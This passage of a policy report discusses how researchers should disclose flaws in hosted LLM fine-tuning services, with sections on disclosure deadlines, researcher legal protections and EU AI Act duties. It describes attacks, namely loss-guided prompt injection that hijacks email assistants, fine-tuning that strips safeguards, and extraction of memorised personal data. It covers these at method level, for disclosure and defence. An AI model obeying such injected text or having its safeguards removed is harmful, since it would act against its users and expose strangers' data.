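Project Zero says publishing a few unfixed vulnerabilities does little to help attackers. Its reports usually describe one part of an attack, and an attacker needs skill and time to build the rest. Someone who can do that could probably have found another way in. Publishing also shows every vendor that Project Zero will enforce its disclosure deadline, so most fixes arrive sooner.

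This argument is persuasive for ordinary software but less so for the loss attack. Labunets's team wrote a program that produces finished prompt injections, which an attacker would only need to get a victim's assistant to read. Using the program takes time and some guesswork but little skill.

A better argument for deadlines is that if a flaw has no complete fix, waiting for one may mean never publishing. Meanwhile, companies keep building on the service without knowing the risk. Publication can protect people even without a patch. For example, a business that learns that planted text can hijack its email assistant can require approval for every message the assistant sends.

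AI may also be making software flaws harder to keep secret. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, describes a "seemingly unending deluge" of vulnerability reports from researchers who use language models to search his projects' software. He questions whether private reporting and agreed publication dates still make sense. If many people can find the same flaw within a week, keeping it secret for 90 days mainly prevents honest users from learning about it. This applies most clearly to open-source code, which anyone can give to a language model. A closed fine-tuning service is harder to search, though a published list of its settings gives an informed attacker a good place to start.

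#### Publish the finding but hold back the tools

When researchers can't reach a vendor and publish on their own, CERT/CC's *Request Guidelines* advise them to release, ideally, only enough for users to understand the problem and protect themselves. For the loss attack, researchers could explain that attackers can use the reported loss to guide injections, name the affected services and give the success rates. They could keep the search program private, because customers can decide whether to trust an assistant with a bank account without seeing the program.

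Kevin Curran, a professor of cyber security at Ulster University, warns that generative AI can quickly turn published demonstration code into a tool for real attacks, which "shrinks the time between disclosure and attack" (quoted in Rowe, *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*). That's a good reason to hesitate before releasing code. But if AI can improve an attacker's code, it can probably also write the code from a detailed paper, so withholding the code may delay attacks by days instead of months.

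CSET argues for releasing exploits more often when the flaw is in a machine-learning system, because such flaws are so hard to patch. A vendor facing an expensive and incomplete fix has a strong incentive to doubt that the flaw matters, and a working demonstration makes the flaw harder to ignore. Project Zero says defenders also use exploit code to test their protections and decide which patches to install first.

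Publishing the code also lets other researchers check the work. Without it, a team that wanted to test the loss attack on other vendors' services would have to rebuild the program first. Researchers can get some of this benefit by sharing the code privately with vendors and a few other research groups, but then they decide who gets it and may leave out a small lab they don't know.

Publishing data extracted from a model needs a stricter rule than publishing attack code. Releasing a list of real email addresses harms the people on it, and defenders can learn just as much from a count and a few redacted examples. Someone who thinks researchers should release all their attack code can still agree that they should never release a stranger's personal details.

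#### Wait until a defense exists

In traditional coordinated disclosure, as Project Zero describes it, the vendor decides when a flaw is published, on the grounds that publishing before a fix exposes users needlessly. Project Zero once followed this practice but abandoned it. The main fine-tuning studies all seem to have been published before a complete defense existed, so this position has more support in older security practice than among researchers who study fine-tuning APIs.

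The argument for withholding details is strong when the people at risk can't act on them. A person whose address a model memorised can't install a patch or delete the address from the model. Publishing a method for recovering such addresses doesn't protect that person, and attackers can use it the same day. The usual argument for disclosure deadlines, that publication helps the public defend itself, mostly doesn't apply here.

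Longer waits also have precedents. Project Zero waited 216 days to disclose Spectre and Meltdown, more than twice its usual time. CERT/CC allows extra time for changes to technical standards, and retraining a model or redesigning a fine-tuning service could take just as long.

Both precedents have an end date, however. A researcher who waits for a vendor to remove all memorised text can't know when that will happen, and the vendor has less reason to hurry. A limited delay is easier to defend. The researcher could agree to wait longer if the vendor says what it is changing and by when, and publish if the vendor misses that date.

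#### Which position fits which flaw

A deadline seems right for the loss attack, because vendors can raise a minimum setting without most honest customers noticing. There is a good case for withholding the program until they have had time to do this. Researchers should disclose that memorised data is a problem, since customers and regulators need to know, but the details of a new extraction method could wait longer. Safeguard removal has been public knowledge since 2023, so keeping another variation secret for months protects little unless it is much cheaper or harder to detect than the known ones.

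Vendors' plans can also affect when researchers should publish. If a researcher reports a flaw in OpenAI's fine-tuning service on 1 December 2026, a 90-day disclosure period ends on 1 March 2027, almost two months after the service stops accepting jobs. OpenAI could reasonably decide not to repair the flaw. But Microsoft will still be fine-tuning GPT-4.1, so the researcher should ask whether the same flaw exists there before treating the closure as a fix.

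### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

*Position* (2024), a paper on AI security reporting, argues that adapting existing processes is "doomed to fail" because AI systems are too different. Unresolved questions include how to treat intellectual property and who owns a vulnerability. Ownership becomes a practical problem when one company hosts another's model.

That verdict seems too pessimistic for fine-tuning services as a group. The ordinary process produced a fix for the loss attack, although slowly and for one vendor. It has helped less with memorisation, where the vendor and the researcher may not agree on what counts as success.

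Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, propose keeping the basic disclosure process and extending it beyond security vulnerabilities. They would add automated checks of reported flaws and an independent panel to settle disputes. A panel could help when a researcher calls a fine-tuning API's loss reporting a flaw and the vendor calls it a documented feature. However, someone would have to pay for the panel, and vendors would have to accept its decisions.

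#### One report for several vendors

Researchers at a 2024 workshop on outside testing of AI called for standard flaw reports, more disclosure programmes, and better ways of sharing reports, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Some of them later built FLARE-AI, an open-source website where anyone can write one report and send it to several organisations.

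In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 existing reporting systems to see why a new one was needed. Only three accepted anonymous reports, eight coordinated with other organisations, and nine had some route to public disclosure. One OpenAI form had seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, had 53. A researcher who finds a flaw affecting several companies may have to fill in several forms, and the companies don't pass reports on to one another by default.

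The team also consulted 49 experts, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Researchers wanted a short form, while recipients of reports wanted more detail. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it, and the reporter's location, but most forms collect only the model's name. FLARE-AI has six required fields, and further questions appear depending on the answers. Reporters can also download the finished report and send it themselves.

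FLARE-AI's definition of a flaw suits fine-tuning services. It covers conditions that allow someone to violate a stated or implied safety or security policy, so a loss report that helps people write prompt injections could qualify even though it works as documented. Each vendor still decides whether to act.

A report can also go through FLARE-AI to CERT/CC, whose staff may contact other affected companies, publish a notice, and assign a CVE ID, a shared catalogue number for the vulnerability. This should make it easier to reach several vendors at once, but it's too early to know whether it leads to faster fixes. In user tests during development, researchers were asked to report flaws they had already found, which is a good way to improve the form but doesn't measure how vendors respond to reports.

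#### Advice from British agencies

*From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its AI Security Institute, examines how far ordinary disclosure practice can help with ways around AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies welcomed programmes that invite the public to report such bypasses, but warned that handling the reports can take a lot of work.

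The agencies want a programme to have a clear scope, and the company to deal with weaknesses it already knows about before inviting outsiders. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique IDs. Rowe adds that the agencies expect developers to have mature security and disclosure processes first, because they may otherwise mishandle reports. This is sensible advice, but a vendor shouldn't use it as an excuse to have no reporting channel. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the companies they studied had none.

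The agencies raised the hardest questions but left them open: how companies should work together on attacks that carry over from one model to another, how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used, and how public the programmes should be. Their post is therefore more useful to a company setting up a programme than to a researcher deciding when to publish.

CERT/CC often finds that vendors new to vulnerability disclosure are surprised by the process, and it compares their reactions to the stages of grief, from denial to acceptance. A researcher who gets an angry first reply may therefore do better to explain the process and involve a coordinator than to publish the next day.

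### An invented case with three vendors

Suppose a university team finds that three fine-tuning services, Alder, Birch and Cedar, report loss values that help attackers write prompt injections. Alder and Birch train their own models, and Cedar hosts one of Alder's. The team could apply the norms above as follows.

1. **Before reporting.** The team tests the full attack only on Alder's service, with its own accounts and invented victims. It runs a few small jobs on the other two to confirm that they report the loss in the same way. It also measures how well the attack works without the loss, so that the vendors can see how much their services contribute.

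2. **Day 0.** The team reports to all three vendors on the same day. If only Alder knew and it raised its minimum learning rate, an attacker who noticed could try the same idea on Birch and Cedar. The team uses FLARE-AI to write one report, sends a copy to CERT/CC, and gives the vendors its code privately. It proposes publication after 90 days. Since CERT/CC normally aims for 45, the team asks for the longer period at once and points out that Google needed 19 weeks to change similar settings.

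3. **Day 7.** Project Zero would now announce the vendors' names and the deadline. For a large product such as an operating system, this tells attackers almost nothing. A fine-tuning service has only a few settings and measurements, so an announcement could lead attackers straight to the loss. The team decides to wait.

4. **Day 20.** Alder accepts the report. Birch replies that the loss is a documented feature and it won't change anything. Cedar hasn't answered. Under Project Zero's rule, the team could publish the details about Birch immediately, but that would expose Alder's and Cedar's customers too. It keeps the agreed date and tells Birch that the public notice will include Birch's explanation. CERT/CC tries to find somebody at Cedar, and the team asks Alder to do the same, since an attacker could use Cedar's service to attack Alder's model.

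5. **Day 50.** Alder raises its minimum learning rate. With Alder's permission, the team repeats its measurements and finds that the model now changes during a job, which spoils most of the losses for an attacker. It tells Alder which other variations it hasn't tested, so that neither of them claims too much for the fix.

6. **Day 80.** Cedar has replied and promises a fix by day 100. The team could delay everything by 10 days, much as Project Zero does when a vendor has a definite date. It agrees, because the delay is short and Cedar has named the change it will make. CERT/CC assigns a CVE ID and shares a draft of the notice with the team and the vendors.

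7. **Day 100.** The team, CERT/CC and the vendors publish together. The notice explains the leak, gives the success rates with and without the loss, and says that Alder and Cedar have made changes but Birch hasn't. It advises companies to require a person's approval before an assistant sends money or private files. The team holds back its search program and the finished injections, because both would still be useful against Birch.

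8. **Day 190.** The team releases the program on a date that it announced in the original notice, unless Birch has a fix under way and asks for a short extension. Birch has had more than six months by then, and other researchers need the program to check the fixes. The team still doesn't release injections that work on current assistants, since people can test a fine-tuning service without them.

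If attackers started using the leak on day 30, the team would have to abandon this schedule. Project Zero uses a seven-day deadline for vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, and CERT/CC also publishes sooner in such cases. The team would probably warn customers within days, even if all three services were still vulnerable, and keep its code private for longer.

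## Legal risk and protection for researchers

The university team in the hypothetical case would probably break the vendors' terms on its first day of testing, and a vendor could close the team's accounts before anyone read the report. This is the most likely penalty for this kind of research. A vendor could also sue for breach of contract, and anti-hacking laws create a smaller risk of a lawsuit or a criminal charge. A researcher who extracts personal data also takes on duties to the people the data describes.

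Most of the available protections cover people who look for security vulnerabilities. They fit findings about memorised text or weakened safeguards less well.

### Accounts and contracts

Vendors' terms often forbid what a researcher wants to do. In 2025, Google's additional terms for the Gemini API barred customers from trying to extract any part of the service, including the underlying data. OpenAI's business terms barred model extraction and attempts to discover the components of its systems. Recovering memorised training text from Gemini would probably breach Google's terms. It's less clear whether the loss attack would, since the attacker only chooses permitted settings and reads a number the vendor reports.

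A vendor is unlikely to sue a researcher, because it would have to show what it lost, and suing a university over an accurate report would look bad. Closing the researcher's account is easier, since it takes minutes and needs no judge. It also does more damage in fine-tuning research than in chatbot research, because a banned researcher loses the private models that prove the finding. At OpenAI, the researcher couldn't start again with a new organisation either, because its fine-tuning service is closed to newcomers.

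Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, say that AI companies discourage safety research "by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers" who demonstrate flaws. Two cases suggest that the threat is real:

- Midjourney, which sells an image generator, repeatedly banned the film artist Reid Southen around the end of 2023, after he showed that it could reproduce frames from well-known films. His finding was close to the extraction of memorised text.
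- In September 2024, OpenAI sent warnings to users who had tried to uncover the hidden reasoning of its o1 model. One of them was Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla's bug bounty for generative AI and said that the warning got in the way of his safety research.

Neither case involved fine-tuning. The vendors in the fine-tuning studies were more cooperative. OpenAI gave Nasr's team special access, and Google changed its settings after hearing from Labunets's team. But researchers finished and published these studies, so we can't learn from them how many others gave up after a warning or never started.

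### Computer-misuse law

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or in a way that exceeds it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that someone who is allowed to access information doesn't exceed their authorisation merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A fine-tuning customer has an account, and the vendor invites them to upload examples, so breaking the terms of service alone is probably not a CFAA offence. Accessing another customer's private model, or returning under a false name after a ban, is much riskier.

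In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors, and a vendor can still sue under the CFAA if it can show enough loss. The department can also change the policy without Congress's approval.

The policy also covers only security. HackerOne (2025), a company that runs bug bounties for other firms, told the US government that the policy doesn't explicitly cover tests for toxic content, unintended outcomes or other harms outside security, so researchers who do such tests "remain exposed to legal risk". HackerOne had asked the department for a policy on AI research in April 2024, according to *Public Policy*, a list of its submissions, and was still asking a year and a half later. The company is right about the gap, though it earns money from outside testing and so has a commercial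 interest in the change.

In fine-tuning research, the gap matters most for work on removing safeguards. A breach between customers is plainly a security flaw, and a researcher could reasonably describe the loss attack as one, because it helps attackers hijack other people's assistants. But someone who trains a model to answer harmful questions and then reports the result is studying safety, so a prosecutor could argue that the policy doesn't apply.

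### Copyright law

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film. Every three years, the US Copyright Office recommends temporary exemptions, which the Librarian of Congress adopts or rejects.

In the 2024 round, researchers sought an exemption for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, including tests for bias and discrimination. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) records that the council, which is an industry group, and a group of academics wanted the exemption to cover good-faith research "not limited to security or safety". The Copyright Office refused the exemption, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. The Library of Congress's final rule (2024) took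 effect on 28 October.

Shira Perlmutter, then head of the Copyright Office, said that the researchers' problems came from companies' control of their platforms, not from copyright law. An exemption from Section 1201 "would not ameliorate their concerns", according to Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*. This is largely correct for fine-tuning research, because an exemption wouldn't stop a vendor from closing a researcher's account.

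The Office also said that common AI research techniques don't violate Section 1201, according to Alger (2024), who quotes Casey Ellis, the founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd. Ellis says that researchers acting in good faith can now use the techniques the Office named without fear of reprisal under the Act. In *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, says only that the ruling lessened the legal risk.

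The caution is justified, because an official's reading of the law gives less protection than an exemption. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that other techniques could still break the law. For example, getting around encryption for AI research that isn't about security is probably still illegal. A researcher who sends jobs through a vendor's documented interface doesn't get around any encryption, so Section 1201 should be a minor worry for most work on fine-tuning services.

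For the next round, the U.S. Copyright Office has grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. Supporters' comments are due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. The deadline for petitions was 24 August 2026, so anyone who missed it must wait about three years to propose an exemption.

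The existing exemption for security research looks likely to be renewed. Blaze and Bellovin, in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, asked the Copyright Office to keep it, and the Office intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices. The renewed exemption would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

### Britain and the European Union

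Parliament passed Britain's Computer Misuse Act in 1990 without a defence for research in the public interest. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, provided they meet certain safeguards.

Legal protection for researchers differs between EU countries. Since 2023, Belgium has protected ethical hackers who mean no harm, do no more than they need to prove the vulnerability, and report it to both the organisation and the national cybersecurity agency. They also need the agency's consent to publish. A Belgian researcher who follows Project Zero's 90-day rule could therefore lose this protection by publishing without consent when the deadline expires. Portugal adopted an exemption in December 2025 that gives researchers 10 days after the fix to delete the data they obtained.

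The Belgian and Portuguese rules cover vulnerabilities in computer systems, and it's unclear whether a court would count a memorised address or a weakened safeguard as one. Portugal's deadline also works only if there is a fix, which may never come for memorised text.

### What vendors promise

A vendor can remove some of this uncertainty by offering its own safe harbour. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67% of the disclosure policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't. Because many of the 264 companies in their study have no policy at all, roughly a fifth of them have such a clause. Even when a policy mentions AI, its safe-harbour clause may not cover AI research.

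IBM (2025) defines good-faith research as testing or investigating "a security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals, the public "and IBM". A researcher might reasonably wonder whether that harm includes embarrassment caused by a published paper.

The code-hosting company GitHub promises not to "pursue civil or criminal action" over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy, and gives researchers a limited exemption from its site policies. If a report affects another company, GitHub may pass on its substance, but only after telling the researcher and getting the other company's commitment not to take legal action. This would be a good rule for vendors that host another company's model. Without such a commitment, a promise from Microsoft wouldn't stop OpenAI from objecting to research on GPT-4.1, or vice versa.

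#### HackerOne's standard wording

HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* describes two standard promises that companies on its platform can adopt. The older one, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, covers research on security flaws and is on by default for new programmes. HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January. It covers tests of how a model behaves, including unintended outputs and ways around its safeguards, but companies have to opt in. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne meant the AI promise to build on the Justice Department's policy.

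A company that adopts either promise authorises the research and agrees not to take legal action over it. HackerOne adds that a good promise should protect research done before the researcher files a report, that the company shouldn't decide alone whether somebody acted in good faith, and that the company shouldn't withdraw the protection afterwards.

A company could adopt the AI version of the safe harbour and still leave its fine-tuning service out of its programme's scope, so researchers have to check both the safe harbour and the list of covered products.

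The table shows what each protection covers. "Unclear" means the researcher would have to persuade someone that the finding is a security flaw.

| Protection | Whom it restrains | Security flaws | Safeguard removal | Memorised personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy, 2022 | Federal prosecutors | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Belgian and Portuguese exemptions | Prosecutors in those countries | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
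| IBM's policy | IBM | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| HackerOne, Gold Standard | Companies that adopt it | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| HackerOne, AI research | Companies that adopt it | Only as part of AI testing | Yes | Probably, as an unintended output |

### The dispute over a broad safe harbour

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to make a legal and a technical promise. The legal promise is not to sue over good-faith research into safety, security or trustworthiness if the researcher followed disclosure rules. The technical promise is not to suspend the accounts of people doing that research.

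Their main argument is that companies otherwise decide who may examine them. A researcher who needs an account next year has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company this year. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection, and wrote that companies' policies often discouraged outside evaluation. HackerOne published its AI wording after that, so some companies may now do better.

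Vendors reasonably worry that attackers would claim the same protection. Someone caught running 90 jobs that train nothing could say they were about to write a report. HackerOne's condition that protection start before the report makes this excuse easier to use.

A vendor gives up very little by promising not to sue honest researchers. It has months to prepare a lawsuit, and by then there is usually evidence of whether the person was a researcher or an attacker. A researcher will probably have notes, invented victims and a small sample of data, while an attacker may have sold the data or used an injection on real people. A safe harbour doesn't protect either of those acts, so the vendor can still sue over them.

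Account suspensions are harder, because a vendor may have to act within hours to stop an attacker from finishing, before it knows who is running the jobs. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting trusted outside bodies, such as universities, approve researchers in advance, or giving suspended researchers a proper appeal. Advance approval suits the loss attack well, because the vendor would know which account was going to run strange jobs and could leave it open while closing others that do the same. Independent researchers with no university to approve them would still need the appeal.

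A vendor could also freeze a suspected account instead of deleting it, blocking new jobs but keeping the trained models and logs until someone has reviewed the case. This would stop an attacker as quickly as a ban and let an honest researcher keep their evidence.

### A stranger's email address

Suppose a researcher at a French university fine-tunes a closed model on the names and addresses of 10 colleagues who have agreed to take part. She then asks it for the addresses of 20 more volunteers. One answer also contains the name and address of a woman who has nothing to do with the study.

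The researcher now holds personal data, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies even if the address is already on the bakery's website. She or her university is responsible for handling the data lawfully. Scientific research can be a lawful reason to keep it, but she may keep only what she needs, for only as long as she needs it. A vendor's safe harbour doesn't change this, because the vendor can promise not to sue the researcher but can't stop the woman from complaining to the French data-protection authority.

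The researcher needs to show that the model produced a real address and, later, to check whether a repaired model still does. She may keep one encrypted copy of the address that only her team can open, and set a date for deleting it. For the later check, she could replace the address with a keyed hash, a code computed from the address with a secret key. If the repaired model produces the same address, hashing it with the same key will give the same code, so she no longer needs a readable copy. The law still treats the code as personal data while she has the key.

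She shouldn't ask the model for more strangers to make the result more impressive. If she needs a larger sample, she can recruit more volunteers.

The GDPR also generally requires the researcher to tell the woman within a month that she holds her data. Research can be exempt when this would take disproportionate effort or seriously harm the study. The researcher might be able to claim disproportionate effort if she held thousands of addresses, but that would be hard to argue for just one. She might still be able to justify waiting until the vendor has acted. Her university's data-protection officer should help her decide, preferably before the experiment.

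The researcher should report the model version, job ID, settings and prompt through the vendor's private channel. The vendor can often find or reproduce the answer from these, so she may not need to send the address. If the vendor does need it, she can send that one address through an encrypted channel. She shouldn't send it to other vendors or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which can handle the case without knowing whose address it is.

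HackerOne advises researchers to ask about borderline conduct before trying it. In this case, she could have asked the vendor what to do if a stranger's details appeared. A written answer would be especially useful under rules like those of Google's Cloud bounty, which forbid access to other people's data. It might also help the vendor, since clear authorisation can, according to HackerOne, help distinguish research from a data breach that a company must report under some privacy laws.

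The researcher can publish the number of correct addresses, how many the model got right without fine-tuning, and the fact that one belonged to someone outside the study. She should use an invented address as an illustration rather than the real one with a few letters hidden, because the bakery's domain name and a first initial could identify a woman who works there. She should keep the training file private unless all 10 colleagues have agreed to its release.

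After the vendor finishes investigating, the researcher should delete her copy of the address and the fine-tuned model. If she keeps the model, anyone who can use her account may be able to get the address from it again.

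## What laws and official standards ask of vendors

A vendor that learns of a flaw from a researcher usually doesn't have to tell a regulator unless somebody has already exploited the flaw or suffered harm, because the binding laws in the EU and the United States mostly require reports of incidents. If nobody is known to have exploited the flaw, these laws require the vendor at most to assess the risk and keep its security adequate. Voluntary standards from Britain and from ETSI, a European standards body, describe the flaws of fine-tuning services more closely, but no regulator can fine a vendor just for ignoring those standards.

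| Instrument | Binding? | Does it reach a hosted fine-tuning service? | What must the vendor do? | What must it report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest | Only through a customer's high-risk product | Make the product resist attacks | Nothing under this article |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Yes, for the most capable models | Reduce large-scale risks and protect the model | Serious incidents |
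| EU Code of Practice | No, but signatories use it to show they comply with Article 55 | Yes, for the same models | Keep safeguards working under attack | Serious incidents, and some flaws indirectly |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | Usually not | Handle vulnerabilities in its products | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| GDPR | Yes | Yes, where personal data is involved | Provide security that suits the risk | Data breaches |
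| State laws on frontier AI | Yes, New York's from January 2027 | Mainly for catastrophic risks | Publish safety plans; undergo audits in Illinois | Mainly serious safety incidents |
| US law on unfair and deceptive practices | Yes | Yes | Keep its promises and treat consumers fairly | Nothing routinely |
| NIST guidance on attacks | No | Yes | Nothing; it describes attacks and defenses | Nothing |
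| UK code and ETSI standard | No | Yes | Control attacks through the interface and test for leaks | Nothing to a regulator |

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for finished AI products, which it calls systems, and for the general-purpose models inside them. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to withstand attacks, including poisoned training data and attempts to obtain confidential information. The duty falls on the company that provides the system, so if a recruitment firm fine-tunes Gemini and sells the result as a ranking tool, the firm, not Google, has to meet Article 15. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

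Google still owes the firm information about the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of a general-purpose model must give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. That would seem to include a warning that fine-tuning on even harmless examples can weaken the model's safety training.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. The provider of such a model must test it against attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. It also has to protect the model, and the physical equipment behind it, well enough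 against cyberattacks (Article 55, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*).

These duties clearly apply to hosted services. The European Commission's guidelines on the Act (2025) count a model as placed on the market when a company first offers it in the EU through an API or a cloud service. It is less clear whether the duties cover a particular flaw. A systemic risk has to be able to spread widely, so a way of hijacking millions of email assistants might qualify, but the recovery of one stranger's address almost certainly wouldn't.

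If a provider put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025, it has until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act's rules for models. This covers GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3 Haiku, so those rules don't yet fully apply to much of what customers can fine-tune today. OpenAI will have closed its own versions of the two GPT models before the 2027 deadline. Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.8 Flash are too recent to get the extra time.

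### The Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the general-purpose AI Code of Practice to help providers comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

The Code's security commitment doesn't fit fine-tuning flaws very well. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* covers risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". A customer who reads the training loss has an account and sees a number the vendor chose to report, so they haven't stolen the model or broken into anything. The commitment is a better fit for a breach between customers, which vendors readily accept as a security flaw.

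The commitment also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. GPT-4.1 is old enough that its provider could probably claim this exemption. The exemption makes sense for theft, because there is little point in guarding weights when better ones are free, but less sense for prompt injection and data extraction, which depend on access to one particular model.

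The safety commitment in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for safeguards that withstand attacks, such as fine-tuning attacks. One suggested measure is to limit API access to vetted users at first. A signatory that sells fine-tuning of a systemic-risk model must therefore test the base model and also account for what customers can turn it into, at least for dangers as grave as help with biological weapons.

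#### What signatories report

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists a deadline of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The longest deadline is 15 days. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says that signatories must also send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

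Signatories of the Code must also check research papers and press reports for incidents, and give outsiders a clear way to report them. A vendor that signed would therefore find it hard to justify missing a published account of an attack on its service.

A vendor may also have to tell the regulator about a flaw that has harmed no one. Before selling a systemic-risk model, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has good reason to think the explanation no longer holds. For example, a vendor that relied on screening training files to prevent biological misuse would probably have to update its report if a researcher showed that the screening was easy to evade, even if no one had exploited the flaw. A loss leak would require an update only if it undermined the vendor's argument about a systemic risk.

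### Who is the provider after fine-tuning

The Commission treats a customer who fine-tunes a model as its provider only if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If every such customer counted as a provider, thousands of small companies would have to write technical documentation for models whose weights they had never seen. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the customer used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model.

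Ordinary customers come nowhere near that. The Commission treats training compute as roughly proportional to the number of parameters $N$ times the amount of training data $D$. Since the customer trains the same model, $N$ cancels:

$\frac{C_{\text{tuning}}}{C_{\text{original}}} \approx \frac{N \, D_{\text{tuning}}}{N \, D_{\text{original}}} = \frac{D_{\text{tuning}}}{D_{\text{original}}}$

If a vendor trained its model on 10 trillion tokens, a customer would have to train on more than 3.3 trillion, counting repeated passes, to become the provider. At the $25 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-4o, this would cost about $83 million. A file at Microsoft's 512-megabyte limit holds roughly 128 million tokens, so training on it for three epochs would fall short by a factor of almost 9,000. Training only an adapter takes even less computation.

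Vendors of closed models rarely publish how much computation they used to train them. If the customer can't find out or estimate the figure, the Commission substitutes a third of the $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold (about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP) for systemic-risk models and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for other models.

A customer that did cross the line would have to document only its changes and new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, though, the customer would take on the Article 55 duties for the modified model and have to notify the Commission.

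#### Small changes with large effects

The compute used to fine-tune a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the change is. The law firm DLA Piper has seen institutions fine-tune open-weight models on fairly small datasets and quickly change what the models could do. Henderson's team removed a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on 10 examples. A customer who did this to a recent model would use too little compute to become its provider under the one-third test.

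The guidelines leave some room to argue otherwise, because the compute test is only "indicative" and the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changed the model. The Commission's FAQ is stricter and says that customers become providers specifically when they cross the one-third threshold. Neither document is binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, though the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

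Someone is still responsible for changes below the Commission's threshold. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk, which implies that the provider should foresee the effects of at least some smaller ones. After three years of published research, vendors can hardly claim that they couldn't foresee the removal of safeguards.

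A footnote in the guidelines supports the same conclusion. It says that whether the original provider or someone else has modified a model depends on the case, and that control over the weights may be an important factor, "for example, in case of fine-tuning via API". The vendor of a fine-tuning service has that control. If that makes the vendor the modifier, the private version is part of the original model's lifecycle, and the vendor's duty to keep assessing systemic risk extends to it. This reading puts the duty on the company that can act, but no court has tested it.

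#### When another company hosts the model

The footnote is harder to apply to Microsoft's service. OpenAI developed GPT-4.1 and remains its provider, much as a developer does after uploading a model to someone else's repository. Microsoft holds the copy that customers train, and it doesn't send their logs to OpenAI. OpenAI could therefore owe the Article 55 duties for a model whose misuse only Microsoft can see.

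The two companies can deal with this in their contract, for example by having Microsoft pass on signs of an attack without naming the customer. The Act's documentation rules mostly require the model's provider to inform the companies downstream, but evidence of a fine-tuning attack has to go from those companies to the provider.

### The first enforcement of the AI Act

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, get access to a model for testing, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026) reports that procedural rules adopted in July provide for access through APIs. An evaluator could use that access to fine-tune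 a model and test whether its safeguards survive.

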